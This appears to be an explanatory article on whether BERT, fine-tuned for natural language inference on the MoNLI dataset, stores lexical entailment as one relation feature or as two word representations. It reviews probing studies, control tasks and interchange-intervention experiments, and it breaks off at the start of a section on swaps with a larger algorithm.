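# Lexical entailment in BERT as one relation feature or two word representations

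## What does the question about BERT and lexical entailment mean?

Lexical entailment is a relation between two words in which the second applies to everything the first applies to. For example, "dog" entails "animal" because every dog is an animal, but "animal" does not entail "dog". The more specific word in such a pair ("dog") is the hyponym, and the more general one ("animal") is the hypernym.

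BERT is a neural network for text that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Other researchers have trained it further to predict whether one sentence follows from another. If two sentences differ in a single word, "dog" in one and "animal" in the other, the right answer depends on which word entails which. A BERT that gets many such pairs right must carry some information about the two words from its input to its answer, and the question is what form that information takes. BERT might reduce the words to one value ("the first entails the second") and discard the words themselves, or it might carry both words along and compare them only near the end. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, reported that a part of BERT that behaves like a record of the relation splits almost perfectly into two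 parts, one for each word.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to explain a network with a simple algorithm, because two algorithms can give the same output on every familiar input but different outputs on an unfamiliar one, or after a change to the network's internal state.

### Inference between sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system receives both sentences and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, or "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Many datasets add a third label, "contradiction". The people who write the examples rely more on everyday judgement than on formal logic, but some patterns are so regular that a rule predicts the label exactly.

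Swapping a word for its hypernym or hyponym is one of these patterns. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved", because "dance" entails "move" and nothing in the sentence interferes. A course notebook by Potts, a co-author of the 2023 paper, gives a trickier example, in which "Every reptile danced" entails "Every turtle moved". The verb again becomes more general, but the noun becomes more specific, from "reptile" to "turtle". The inference still holds because "every" reverses the direction of entailment for the noun.

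"Not" also reverses entailment for everything in its scope. Anyone who dances moves, so anyone who does not move does not dance. Linguists call expressions with this effect downward monotone. They reverse the direction of entailment between the sentences without changing the relation between the two words.

### How BERT arrives at a label

BERT takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special token, [CLS], at the front of every input and a separator token between the two sentences. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the size of BERT discussed here. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence.

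Twelve layers then revise the vectors in sequence, so each token gets a new vector at every layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the input. It mixes information from their vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the token's own vector. Each layer uses twelve such sets of weights ("heads") in parallel, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately.

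BERT's [CLS] token comes first in the input and doesn't stand for a word. Because attention in BERT runs in both directions, the [CLS] vector can draw on "pug", "dog" and "not". In GPT, a token can draw only on tokens to its left, so a token in first position would pick up nothing about the rest of the text.

In pre-training, the first of BERT's two training stages, Devlin and colleagues picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether the second of two passages came after the first. The text was 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia. It has no labels marking a pug as a kind of dog, so whatever BERT learned about the two words at this stage came from how people use them.

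The second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts all the network's weights on labelled examples of one task. It adds only one row of 768 weights for each possible label. If *C* is the [CLS] vector after the last layer and *W* is the table of new weights, the scores for the labels are *CW*ᵀ. To get each score, the network multiplies the entries of *C* by the matching weights in that label's row and adds the products. It then returns the label with the highest score. Everything that decides the label therefore has to reach the last [CLS] vector, which is why Geiger and colleagues searched only [CLS] vectors in 2023. The earlier [CLS] vectors may also contain information used to work out the label, but the network's design does not determine what form it takes there.

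### A dataset that turns on one word

To study this reasoning in isolation, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a dataset called Monotonicity NLI, or MoNLI. They drew a random sentence from SNLI, a large collection of inference examples, and picked a noun in it. They looked the noun up in WordNet, a database that links English words to their hypernyms and hyponyms. They kept each hypernym or hyponym that also occurs in SNLI's training data and that left the sentence grammatical and coherent when it replaced the noun. They did this by hand, discarding examples that sounded unnatural and correcting spelling errors. Because the sentences and words all come from SNLI, unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain why a system trained on SNLI fails on MoNLI.

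Each substitution yields two examples, one in each direction. The two sentences differ in one word, which is called the premise word in the premise and the hypothesis word in the hypothesis. For example, one original sentence is "The three children are not holding plants". WordNet lists "flowers" as a hyponym of "plants", so the substitution gives "The three children are not holding flowers". The label is entailment when the original sentence is the premise, because children who hold no plants hold no flowers. In the other direction the label is neutral, since the children may be holding ferns.

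Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the labels of the two inferences, although the relation between "flowers" and "plants" stays the same. Children who are holding flowers are holding plants, so the flowers sentence now entails the plants sentence, but the plants sentence no longer entails the flowers sentence.

MoNLI has 2,678 examples, and in 1,202 of them the substituted word is in the scope of "not". Since every pair appears in both directions, entailment and neutral are equally common. A system that got every word relation right but ignored "not" would label those 1,202 examples wrongly and the other 1,476 correctly, scoring 55 per cent.

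One sentence can produce many examples. "The man does not own a dog" appears with two words broader than "dog" ("mammal" and "animal") and 24 narrower ones, from "pug" to "Rottweiler", which makes 52 examples. The data files that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) released also record how far apart the two words are in WordNet. For example, "pug" is one step from "dog", and "dog" is seven steps from "animal".

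A very short algorithm labels the whole dataset without error. The 2020 paper gives it the name INFER:

1. Find the relation between the premise word and the hypothesis word, and store it as *lexrel*. The value is "forward" if the premise word entails the hypothesis word and "reverse" if the hypothesis word entails the premise word.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
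3. Otherwise return *lexrel* as it stands.

A returned value of "forward" means entailment, and "reverse" means neutral. For the two sentences about plants and flowers, with "plants" as the premise word, step 1 gives "reverse" and step 2 changes it to "forward", so the label is entailment.

INFER always gives the correct label on MoNLI because it follows the procedure Geiger and colleagues used to build the dataset. But it is only a hypothesis about how BERT works. If BERT does work this way, some part of its internal state stores *lexrel*, and the later layers use that part to compute the label.

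Because of the reversal in step 2, BERT's layers must combine the relation with the presence of "not" before the final classifier. The classifier only forms weighted sums, so it cannot make "forward" count towards entailment in one case and against it in another. If the last [CLS] vector held the two pieces of information separately, without combining them, the classifier could not produce the right labels.

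### Three readings of what BERT stores

*Lexrel* is one value computed from two words, and BERT could work without representing it separately. There are at least three possibilities for what the [CLS] vector holds at the stage where INFER has *lexrel*. The pair "pug, dog", with "pug" as the premise word, shows how they differ.

On the single-relation reading, BERT stores the relation between the two words as one value and discards the words themselves. It would store the same value, "forward", for "pug, dog" and "elm, tree". Later computation could then work the same way for every pair of words, since only this value and the presence of "not" would matter.

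In the word-pair reading, BERT stores the two words and works out the relation from them later. It stores "pug" as the premise word and "dog" as the hypothesis word. The order matters because "dog, pug" has the opposite relation. This preserves the identity of both words, but some later part of the network has to contain, in effect, the information that pugs are dogs and elms are trees.

The generality reading lies between the single-relation and word-pair readings. On this reading, BERT stores only how general each word is. For "pug, dog", it stores something like "very specific" for the premise word and "fairly specific" for the hypothesis word. As on the single-relation reading, BERT does not store what the words are about, but it still has two separate items to compare, as on the word-pair reading.

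| Premise word, hypothesis word | Single-relation reading keeps | Word-pair reading keeps | Generality reading keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| pug, dog | forward | "pug"; "dog" | very specific; fairly specific |
| elm, tree | forward | "elm"; "tree" | very specific; fairly specific |
| dog, animal | forward | "dog"; "animal" | fairly specific; very general |
| dog, pug | reverse | "dog"; "pug" | fairly specific; very specific |

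Two words' degrees of generality are enough to determine their relation in MoNLI, because one word in every example is a hypernym of the other. They would not be enough if MoNLI included pairs like "elm, dog", since "dog" is more general than "elm", just as it is more general than "Rottweiler", but no elm is a dog. Let *g*(*w*), the generality of a word *w*, be, say, the length of the longest chain of hyponyms below *w*. As long as these chains never loop, a hypernym always has a longer chain below it than any of its hyponyms. The relation is then "forward" exactly when *g*(premise word) is smaller than *g*(hypothesis word).

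The readings are also nested. The two words determine how general each one is, and the two degrees of generality determine the relation, at least on MoNLI. Neither step can be reversed. For example, knowing that the relation is "forward" doesn't tell you that one of the words is "pug". A vector that encodes both words therefore implicitly encodes the information needed for the other readings.

The dispute is about whether the part of the [CLS] vector that records lexical entailment still contains the words. BERT does have the words elsewhere, since "pug" and "dog" are tokens in its input and have their own vectors from the start.

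### Why correct answers do not decide

All three readings describe systems that agree with one another on the label for every example in MoNLI. Each reading predicts a perfect score, and in the 2023 experiment the fine-tuned BERT labelled even the held-out examples without error.

Other systems would also do well, including some that nobody would credit with lexical entailment. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a lookup table listing each word pair's label with and without "not" would pass any test whose pairs had all occurred in training. They therefore split the "not" examples so that the words substituted in the test were never substituted in the training examples. This rules out the lookup table but none of the three readings, because a system of any of these kinds could treat a new pair as it treats the old ones, provided that pre-training had supplied what it needed about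 the new words.

A further weakness of that split is that someone who had the list of pairs and saw only the premise word could label 196 of the 200 test examples correctly. "Pug" occurs only with "dog", and "building" only with kinds of building. Only "dog" occurs with both broader and narrower words, and when it is the premise word, the hypothesis word is a kind of dog in 44 of 48 examples. BERT had no such list, but a rough sense that "building" has many kinds under it and "steakhouse" does not could have let it label many of the examples correctly from one word alone.

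Harder test items would help a little. Given "pug" and "vehicle", a system that only compared generality would wrongly classify a pug as a vehicle, and that error would support the generality reading. A correct answer would be less informative because several mechanisms could produce it. The network might compare generality and separately check whether the two words belong to the same subject, it might store both words, or it might store a relation with a third value for "unrelated".

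Geiger and colleagues took their networks' success on new words as evidence that the networks compute the relation between the words. In the same passage, they called this evidence weak because passing such a test has no formal link to any particular internal structure. The test compares inputs with outputs, so it can't distinguish between the three readings, which differ only in what happens between input and output.

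## What can a probe show about a relation between two words?

Testing the three readings requires examining BERT's internal vectors. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's vectors without changing the network. If the probe does well on new examples, the vectors carry information about the property. A relation between two words is awkward to probe for because a classifier can often predict it from something simpler.

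### Classifiers that learned about one word

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) documented the problem three years before BERT appeared. Models at the time gave each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in text. Levy and colleagues built nine sets of these vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and trained classifiers to decide whether a word *x* entails a word *y*. Some classifiers received the two words' vectors joined end to end, some the difference *y* − *x*, and some only the vector for *x* or for *y*.

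The pairs came from five datasets. Two contain hypernyms, and the others include looser kinds of entailment, such as "coat" and "warmth". At first Levy and colleagues divided each dataset at random into training and test pairs. On the largest dataset, BLESS, a classifier given only the identity of the second word, *y*, and no vector for either word, reached an F1 score of 0.960. (F1 combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are accepted, and 1 is perfect.) Adding the vectors did not raise the score. The classifier had in effect memorised which second words usually appear in entailing pairs.

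To prevent this, they split the vocabulary instead, so that no test word occurred in training, which removed about half of each dataset. The best score on BLESS fell to 0.665. A classifier with only *y* as input still scored within five points of the best classifier on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs before the split | Best trained classifier (F1) | Only *y* (F1) | Cosine similarity of *x* and *y* (F1) |
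|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Its value doesn't depend on their order, so it can't distinguish "dog, animal" from "animal, dog", yet it beat every trained classifier on two datasets.

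In the most direct test, Levy and colleagues recombined the first and second words of the true pairs in each test set to make false pairs such as "banana, animal". A classifier that had learned the relation would reject these. Across all the datasets and set-ups, the classifiers accepted false pairs about 0.935 times as often as true ones, so a classifier that accepted 80 per cent of the true pairs would typically accept about 75 per cent of the false ones.

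Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned whether *y* is a "prototypical hypernym", meaning a word that typically names a category, and to a lesser extent whether *x* is a typical member of one. Word vectors of this kind contain clues to whether a word names a category, because category words tend to follow "other", "any" and "kinds of", and to precede "such" and "including".

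### Why joining two vectors is not enough

The explanation lies in the arithmetic of a linear classifier, which multiplies every number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If the input is two joined vectors, the weights fall into two blocks, *w*₁ for the first word and *w*₂ for the second:

score(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁·*x* + *w*₂·*y* + *b*

Here *w*₁·*x* is a number that depends only on the first word, *w*₂·*y* depends only on the second, and *b* is a constant, so no term depends on both words. The classifier accepts the pair if the three terms sum to more than zero. Using the difference *y* − *x* as the input doesn't add such a term, since it is the case in which *w*₁ equals −*w*₂.

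It follows that exchanging the second words of two pairs leaves the total of their scores unchanged:

score(pug, dog) + score(elm, tree) = score(pug, tree) + score(elm, dog)

Both sides add up the same four single-word scores and two constants. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so the right side is positive too. The classifier must then accept at least one of the false pairs, no matter how much training data it has.

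Suppose that each word's vector contains one number for how general the word is, with 1 for "pug", 2 for "dog" and 3 for "animal", and that the classifier subtracts the first word's number from the second's. "Pug, dog" and "dog, animal" each score 1, and "pug, animal" scores 2. The reversed pairs all score below zero, so the classifier gets the direction of every true pair right. But "furniture" is about as general as "animal", so it also gets a 3. "Pug, furniture" then scores 2, the same as "pug, animal", and the classifier wrongly accepts it as entailment.

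A classifier needs a term that multiplies numbers from the two words' vectors to avoid this mistake. Suppose a second number in each vector gives the word's subject, +1 for animals and −1 for furniture, and the score is now the difference in generality, plus twice the product of the subject numbers, minus 2. The score stays at 2 for "pug, animal", where the product is 1, but drops to −2 for "pug, furniture", where the product is −1.

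Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) use this type of probe, called a bilinear probe, in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. It scores a pair as *x*ᵀ*Wy*, where *W* is a table of weights with one entry for each combination of a number in *x* and a number in *y*. They also include unrelated pairs and use different words for training and testing.

A bilinear probe can compute the relation from the two words itself, so its success would show that the vectors contain enough information about the words, but not that BERT had already compared them. A linear probe on a single vector is too weak to make the comparison, so its success is stronger evidence that BERT did, provided that the test includes pairs like "pug, furniture".

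Levy and colleagues also tried adding the similarity of *x* and *y* to their classifiers. The ratio of accepted false pairs to accepted true pairs fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but overall performance improved only slightly. They suspected that the vectors lacked information about how the two words are related. From a phrase like "animals such as pugs", the vector for "animals" records that "such" came next, and the vector for "pugs" records that "such" came two words before, but neither records that "animals" and "pugs" occurred together.

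This last difficulty may not apply to BERT, because attention lets the vector for "pug" in one sentence depend on "dog" in the other.

### The probes on MoNLI

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues probed a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI and then on MoNLI examples with "not". They took the vectors of three tokens ([CLS], the premise word and the hypothesis word) in each of the twelve layers, which gives 36 locations. At each location they trained one probe to predict *lexrel*, the relation between the two words, and another to predict the label that INFER returns. The probes were linear classifiers with 4 hidden units. Two successive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the hidden units do not add the missing product term.

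The probes predicted *lexrel* with high accuracy at every location except the [CLS] vector in layers 1 and 2, and predicted the label well everywhere except the [CLS] vector in layers 1 to 4. In layers 3 and 4, then, probes on the [CLS] vector could predict the relation between the words well, but not the relation between the sentences. Geiger and colleagues suggested that BERT may store *lexrel* there before combining it with "not", as INFER does. They also cautioned that probes find only correlations and can't establish whether BERT uses the information.

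The probe results also call for caution because Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated the probes on all of MoNLI, so no words were new at evaluation. In addition, the premise word alone is often enough to predict the answer. A probe on that word's vector could therefore do well by recognising "pug" as a word usually paired with a broader one, whether or not BERT had compared it with "dog".

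The more serious problem is that the two words' generality is enough to determine *lexrel* on MoNLI, so a linear probe can predict it on any of the three readings:

- If the [CLS] vector stores the relation as one value, the probe needs only the direction that carries it.
- If it stores the two words in separate parts, the probe's score is again *w*₁·*x* + *w*₂·*y*, and suitable weights pick out how general each word is.
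- If it stores only two degrees of generality, the probe subtracts one from the other.

The second case assumes that generality is easy to extract from BERT's word vectors, and some evidence supports this. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Limisiewicz and Mareček predicted a word's depth in the WordNet hierarchy from only about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors. Depth counts the steps down from the top of the hierarchy, so more general words tend to have lower depth.

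The failures in layers 1 and 2 do not distinguish between the readings either. The [CLS] vector is the same for every input when it enters the first layer, and two layers of attention may be too few to add much information about either word.

If a linear probe on the [CLS] vector accepted "pug, dog" and "elm, tree" but rejected "pug, tree" and "elm, dog", it could not be adding two single-word scores, and the vector would have to contain something that depends on the two words jointly. MoNLI has no such mismatched pairs, so results on it can't rule out this kind of adding. The same doubt applies to the part of the [CLS] vector that Geiger, Wu and colleagues found in 2023, since they also used MoNLI to search for it.

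### What random labels rule out

Geiger and colleagues did guard against a different error, in which a probe scores high because it can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. This "control task" has no linguistic content, so a probe can learn it only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

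Their results for predicting parts of speech show why accuracy alone can mislead. The vectors came from ELMo, a network slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task but 92.8 on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Geiger and colleagues therefore chose small linear probes, which showed high selectivity wherever they predicted *lexrel* well.

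Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probing. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed label, whereas in language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that this may make the task too easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which complicates using it to measure the probe alone.

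On MoNLI, it also matters that Geiger and colleagues assigned the control task's random labels to whole examples. The fact that "pug" usually comes with a broader word is therefore no help on the control task, though it helps a great deal on the real one. A probe that relied on single words could thus show high selectivity.

A stricter control assigns random labels according to the suspected shortcut. In one control, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position the same random label, because a probe might succeed just by inferring position. Even this kind of control would not show whether a probe relies on generality, because generality is real information in the vectors, not something the probe has memorised. High selectivity is good evidence that the information comes from the network, but it does not show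 which information the probe uses.

### Other evidence from BERT

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, came closer to the test that MoNLI lacks. They added their own word pairs to MoNLI's and labelled each pair as forward, reverse or neither. They put the pairs into sentences that either preserve or reverse entailment, and shared no pair or sentence frame between training and test. Their linear probes received the vectors of the two words, joined end to end. For the control task, they gave each word pair a random label and kept it the same wherever the pair occurred.

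Probes of a BERT model fine-tuned only on SNLI identified the word relation in 51 per cent of cases, a weak result given that always guessing the same relation could score 40 per cent. They did better at detecting whether the sentence reversed entailment, scoring 73 per cent. RoBERTa, a larger network with BERT's design, showed the opposite pattern after training on a different inference dataset. Its probes scored 84 per cent on the word relation and 59 per cent on whether the sentence reversed entailment.

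A probe that put every related pair in the right order and never answered "neither" would score 81 per cent, because "neither" accounts for only 19 per cent of the test examples. RoBERTa's overall score of 84 per cent therefore does not rule out the generality reading. BERT's low score leaves all three readings open, because that model had no training on MoNLI, and information that a linear probe misses in the word vectors may still be present in another form or in the [CLS] vector.

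BERT is also inconsistent about hypernyms before fine-tuning. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested it on filling the gap in 576 sentences such as "A robin is a ...", with nine categories to choose from. It picked the right category 67.5 per cent of the time, but only 44.1 per cent in the plural version ("Robins are ..."). It got both versions right for only 36.6 per cent of the words. One of its errors was to classify cars as trees. BERT doesn't apply whatever it has learned from text about words like "car" and "vehicle" equally in singular and plural sentences.

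The same researchers trained a probe on pairs of BERT vectors, taking each word from a separate Wikipedia sentence. The probe received the two vectors, their difference and their product, so it could compare the words. The false pairs were difficult because each used a wrong category from the same broad domain. The probe reached 92.8 per cent accuracy when the test categories had appeared in training, but only 58.5 per cent when they were new, where guessing gives 50. A version that received only the hypernym (the category word) stayed near chance in both settings, so this time a preference for certain category words can't explain the high score.

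BERT's word vectors evidently carry information about what kind of thing a word names, as well as how general the word is. "Vehicle" and "building" are about equally general, so a probe that used only generality could hardly have reached 92.8 per cent. But the drop to 58.5 per cent suggests that the probe learned a separate test for each category rather than a general test for entailment. That fits well with a network that stores words separately and compares them in later layers. It doesn't refute the single-relation reading, because BERT never received the two words in the same input, so it couldn't have stored a relation between them.

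Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, examined BERT's attention weights instead of its vectors. They wrote sentences that state a hypernym relation, such as "I like ravens and other animals", and made two false versions of each. One replaced the hypernym with a word about as general ("I like ravens and other people"), and the other replaced it with a word similar to the first noun ("I like ravens and other crows"). They recorded the attention between the two words in all twelve heads of each of the twelve layers, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting 144 numbers.

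The classifier was 88 per cent accurate at separating true sentences from those with an equally general but false hypernym, and 84 per cent accurate at separating them from those with a similar word. Neither generality nor similarity alone can explain both results. However, Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mainly be separating sensible sentences from absurd ones. They also don't mention keeping the five sentences made from each word pair together when dividing the data, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the word pairs used to test it.

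Attention weights describe how much information passes between tokens, not what a vector stores afterwards. BERT could attend differently to "ravens" and "people", and the [CLS] vector could then store a relation between them, the two words separately, or how general each word is. More recent probes, such as those in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), test whether the predicted relation flips in newer language models when the two words are swapped.

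Even a probe that identified the relation beyond doubt would not show whether the network uses it. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. They trained linear probes for the word relation on the last [CLS] vector, removed the directions the probes relied on, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing. In one RoBERTa network, the probe's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 40.2 per cent, but accuracy on the inference task itself stayed within a tenth of a point of 79.8 per cent.

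This result may not mean that the network ignored the relation, because Rozanova and colleagues concluded that the deletion was ineffective. When they removed the directions that predicted the entailment label itself, the network's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, even though the last [CLS] vector is the classifier's only source for that label. They thought the deletion had probably removed too few directions from such a large vector.

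## What did behaviour tests and vector swaps show?

The probes did not show whether BERT uses the information they found. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) looked for other evidence by testing BERT on new combinations of words and "not". They also replaced vectors partway through the network's computation and recorded whether the answer changed. These experiments appear in *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, an early version of their paper on MoNLI.

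### BERT before it had learned about "not"

The first test used BERT and two older networks, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which match up the words of the two sentences. All three were trained on SNLI but not on MoNLI. Scores below are percentages, and guessing on MoNLI would give 50.

| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| Decomposable Attention | 85.1 | 84.8 | 16.1 |
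| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT's 2.2 per cent is too far below 50 to come from guessing. A network would score about that if it represented the word relations correctly but its answers were unaffected by "not".

BERT had little chance to learn about negation from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues added MNLI, another inference dataset, which has about 18,000 such examples, but the results hardly changed. They concluded that these examples rarely require the reasoning that MoNLI tests. The failure could therefore come from the training data rather than a limit on what BERT can learn.

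### New words with "not"

They fine-tuned the networks on negated MoNLI examples and tested them on negated examples that used different words. The 1,002 examples available for training use words such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the 200 test examples use words such as "dog", "building" and "ball". They tried different amounts of training data and kept the version of each network with the best average score on SNLI and the negated test examples.

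BERT now labelled 90.0 per cent of the negated test examples correctly and still scored 90.5 per cent on SNLI, almost as high as before. The 90.0 per cent is probably slightly inflated, because Geiger and colleagues used the test scores to choose the version of the model. The two older networks also learned to handle the negated examples, but their SNLI scores dropped.

BERT's knowledge of the new words came mostly from pre-training. A pre-trained BERT that was trained on the negated examples but not on SNLI scored 98.5 per cent on the test, while one with neither pre-training nor SNLI training scored 62.3 per cent.

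Geiger and colleagues argued that a network can pass this test only by learning to reverse the word relation in general, so the identity of the words "must be abstracted away". The training examples include both relations equally often, which is enough for a network to learn what "not" does to each. But in the published version, they called this evidence weak.

That caution is justified, because a network could pass the test while storing the two words separately. Suppose BERT does this, and its later layers learned to compare the words in pre-training. Fine-tuning then only has to make those layers compare the words in the opposite order when "not" is present. For "not dog, not pug", the network would check whether "pug" entails "dog" and answer "entailment". It would generalise to any pair of words it could already compare, without storing the relation as a separate value before taking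 "not" into account.

So the step that handles "not" must work for many different words, but the vectors that feed into it may still contain information about the specific words. The low score without pre-training doesn't help decide between the interpretations, because all of them require BERT to have some knowledge of the new words.

### How a swap works

An interchange intervention tests what a vector does by putting it into a different computation. While the network processes one input, the base, the intervention replaces a vector with one from a second input, the source.

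Geiger and colleagues illustrated this with two simplified examples. In the base, the premise is "this not tree" and the hypothesis is "this not elm". The relation between "tree" and "elm" is "reverse", and "not" turns it into "forward", so the label is entailment. In the source, the premise is "a pug runs" and the hypothesis is "a dog runs". The relation between "pug" and "dog" is "forward" and there is no "not", so the label is also entailment.

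The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run BERT on the source and save the vector at a chosen location, such as the hypothesis word's vector in layer 3.
2. Run BERT on the base as far as that layer, and replace the vector at the same location with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and record the label.
4. Run INFER on the base with *lexrel* set to its value for the source, and check whether the label is the same.

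In this case INFER predicts "neutral". The swap sets *lexrel* to "forward", but the base still contains "not", which turns "forward" into "reverse". This prediction is informative because BERT should label both original inputs as entailment, so the output would stay at entailment if the vector simply carried the source's final label.

For a base *b*, a source *s* and a location *L*, the hypothesis that BERT stores *lexrel* at *L* amounts to an equation:

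BERT(*b*, with *L* taken from *s*) = INFER(*b*, with *lexrel* taken from *s*)

The swap should reverse the label if the two inputs have different word relations and leave it unchanged if they have the same relation, even if the words are completely different.

### Seven million swaps

MoNLI's 2,678 examples form about 7 million ordered pairs of base and source. Testing every pair at each of the 36 locations from the probing experiment would have taken more than 250 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried a random sample of swaps at each location in the network they had probed. The most promising location was the hypothesis word's vector in layer 3, so they ran all 7 million swaps there.

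BERT did not behave like INFER across the whole dataset. The researchers therefore looked for subsets of examples within which every swap gave the label INFER predicts, and found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest had 9,506 successful swaps between different examples. The subsets do not overlap and together contain 245 examples, about 9 per cent of MoNLI. Swaps between examples from different subsets could still fail.

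Geiger and colleagues treated the examples as points in a graph and linked two points if the swaps between them agreed with INFER. A suitable subset is then a clique, a group in which every point is linked to every other. No known method finds the largest clique in a big graph efficiently, so they used a greedy search, which makes the best-looking choice at each step without reconsidering it. The search began with all the examples and first removed those with the fewest links in which a swap had changed BERT's output. It then kept removing the example with the fewest links of any kind until only a clique remained.

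The first stage prevents a location from passing the test merely because it has no effect on BERT's output. At such a location, every swap between two examples with the same word relation would leave the label unchanged, as INFER predicts, and hundreds of such examples would form a clique. A useful subset must contain both relations and include swaps that reverse the label.

Subsets this large are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. If each pair of examples had an independent 50 per cent chance of being linked, the expected number of cliques with *k* examples would be the number of possible groups of *k* examples, multiplied by ½ once for every pair in the group. A group of 37 has 666 pairs, so the expected number of cliques of that size is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, despite the enormous number of possible groups in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues put the expected number of cliques with more than 20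 examples at less than 10⁻⁸.

This calculation rules out random answers but not other kinds of regular behaviour. The swaps are not independent of one another. If a vector carries some property of the hypothesis word that usually goes with one relation, thousands of swaps can succeed for that one reason.

### A stored word could produce the same swaps

Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". The swaps show that, on the four subsets, the chosen vector affects the answer in the way *lexrel* would. They do not establish whether the vector contains the relation itself. The objection that follows is based on the experiment's design, not on a result from it.

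The replaced vector is at the hypothesis word's position and could store just that word. The premise word's vector stays in place, so later layers could compare the base's premise word with the source's hypothesis word. The table shows what would then happen in sentences without "not".

| Base (premise word, hypothesis word) | Source | Relation after the swap, according to INFER | Pair left to compare if the vector stores only a word | Relation of that pair |
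|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, pug | dog, animal | forward | dog, animal | forward |
| dog, pug | cat, animal | forward | dog, animal | forward |
| tree, elm | pug, dog | forward | tree, dog | neither |

In the first two rows, a stored word and a stored relation give the same result. This always happens when the base and source share a premise word, as in the first row, because putting in the source's hypothesis word recreates the source's pair. The two give different results only in the third row, whose words come from different subjects.

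The words in the largest subset therefore matter. According to Geiger and colleagues, it covers only 13 of MoNLI's 69 distinct hyponyms and reflects "a coherent semantic space". (Their appendix lists words like "person" and "dog" under "hyponyms", so the count may be of the broader word in each pair.) They took this coherence as a sign that the subset was not random, but it also means that the subset may contain few swaps like the one in the third row.

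A vector that stored a word would fail some swaps even within one subject, because they leave pairs such as "cat, pug", which have neither relation. A vector that recorded only how general one word is could do better. The one-word shortcut in MoNLI suggests that a broad hypothesis word usually means "forward" and a narrow one usually means "reverse". If later layers relied on this cue, replacing "elm" with "dog" would change "reverse" to "forward" even with "tree" as the premise word.

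The position doesn't rule out a relation feature either. By layer 3, three rounds of attention could have carried information from the premise word into the hypothesis word's vector, so that vector could already contain the relation.

The failures outside the subsets are also ambiguous. If BERT stored "forward" in the same form for every pair of words, and only in this vector, swaps should have worked across subjects. They failed over most of MoNLI, which is evidence against that. But by layer 3, other vectors could also have picked up information about the base's original hypothesis word, which could make a swap fail even if the replaced vector did contain the relation.

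Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might follow INFER on more examples than they found. It might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and the greedy search could have missed larger subsets. They also suspected that whole vectors were too coarse a unit to swap. A vector of 768 numbers can hold the word, the relation and much else, and swapping the vector replaces all of them. Later work on BERT addressed this by swapping only selected subspaces.

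### Swaps with a larger algorithm

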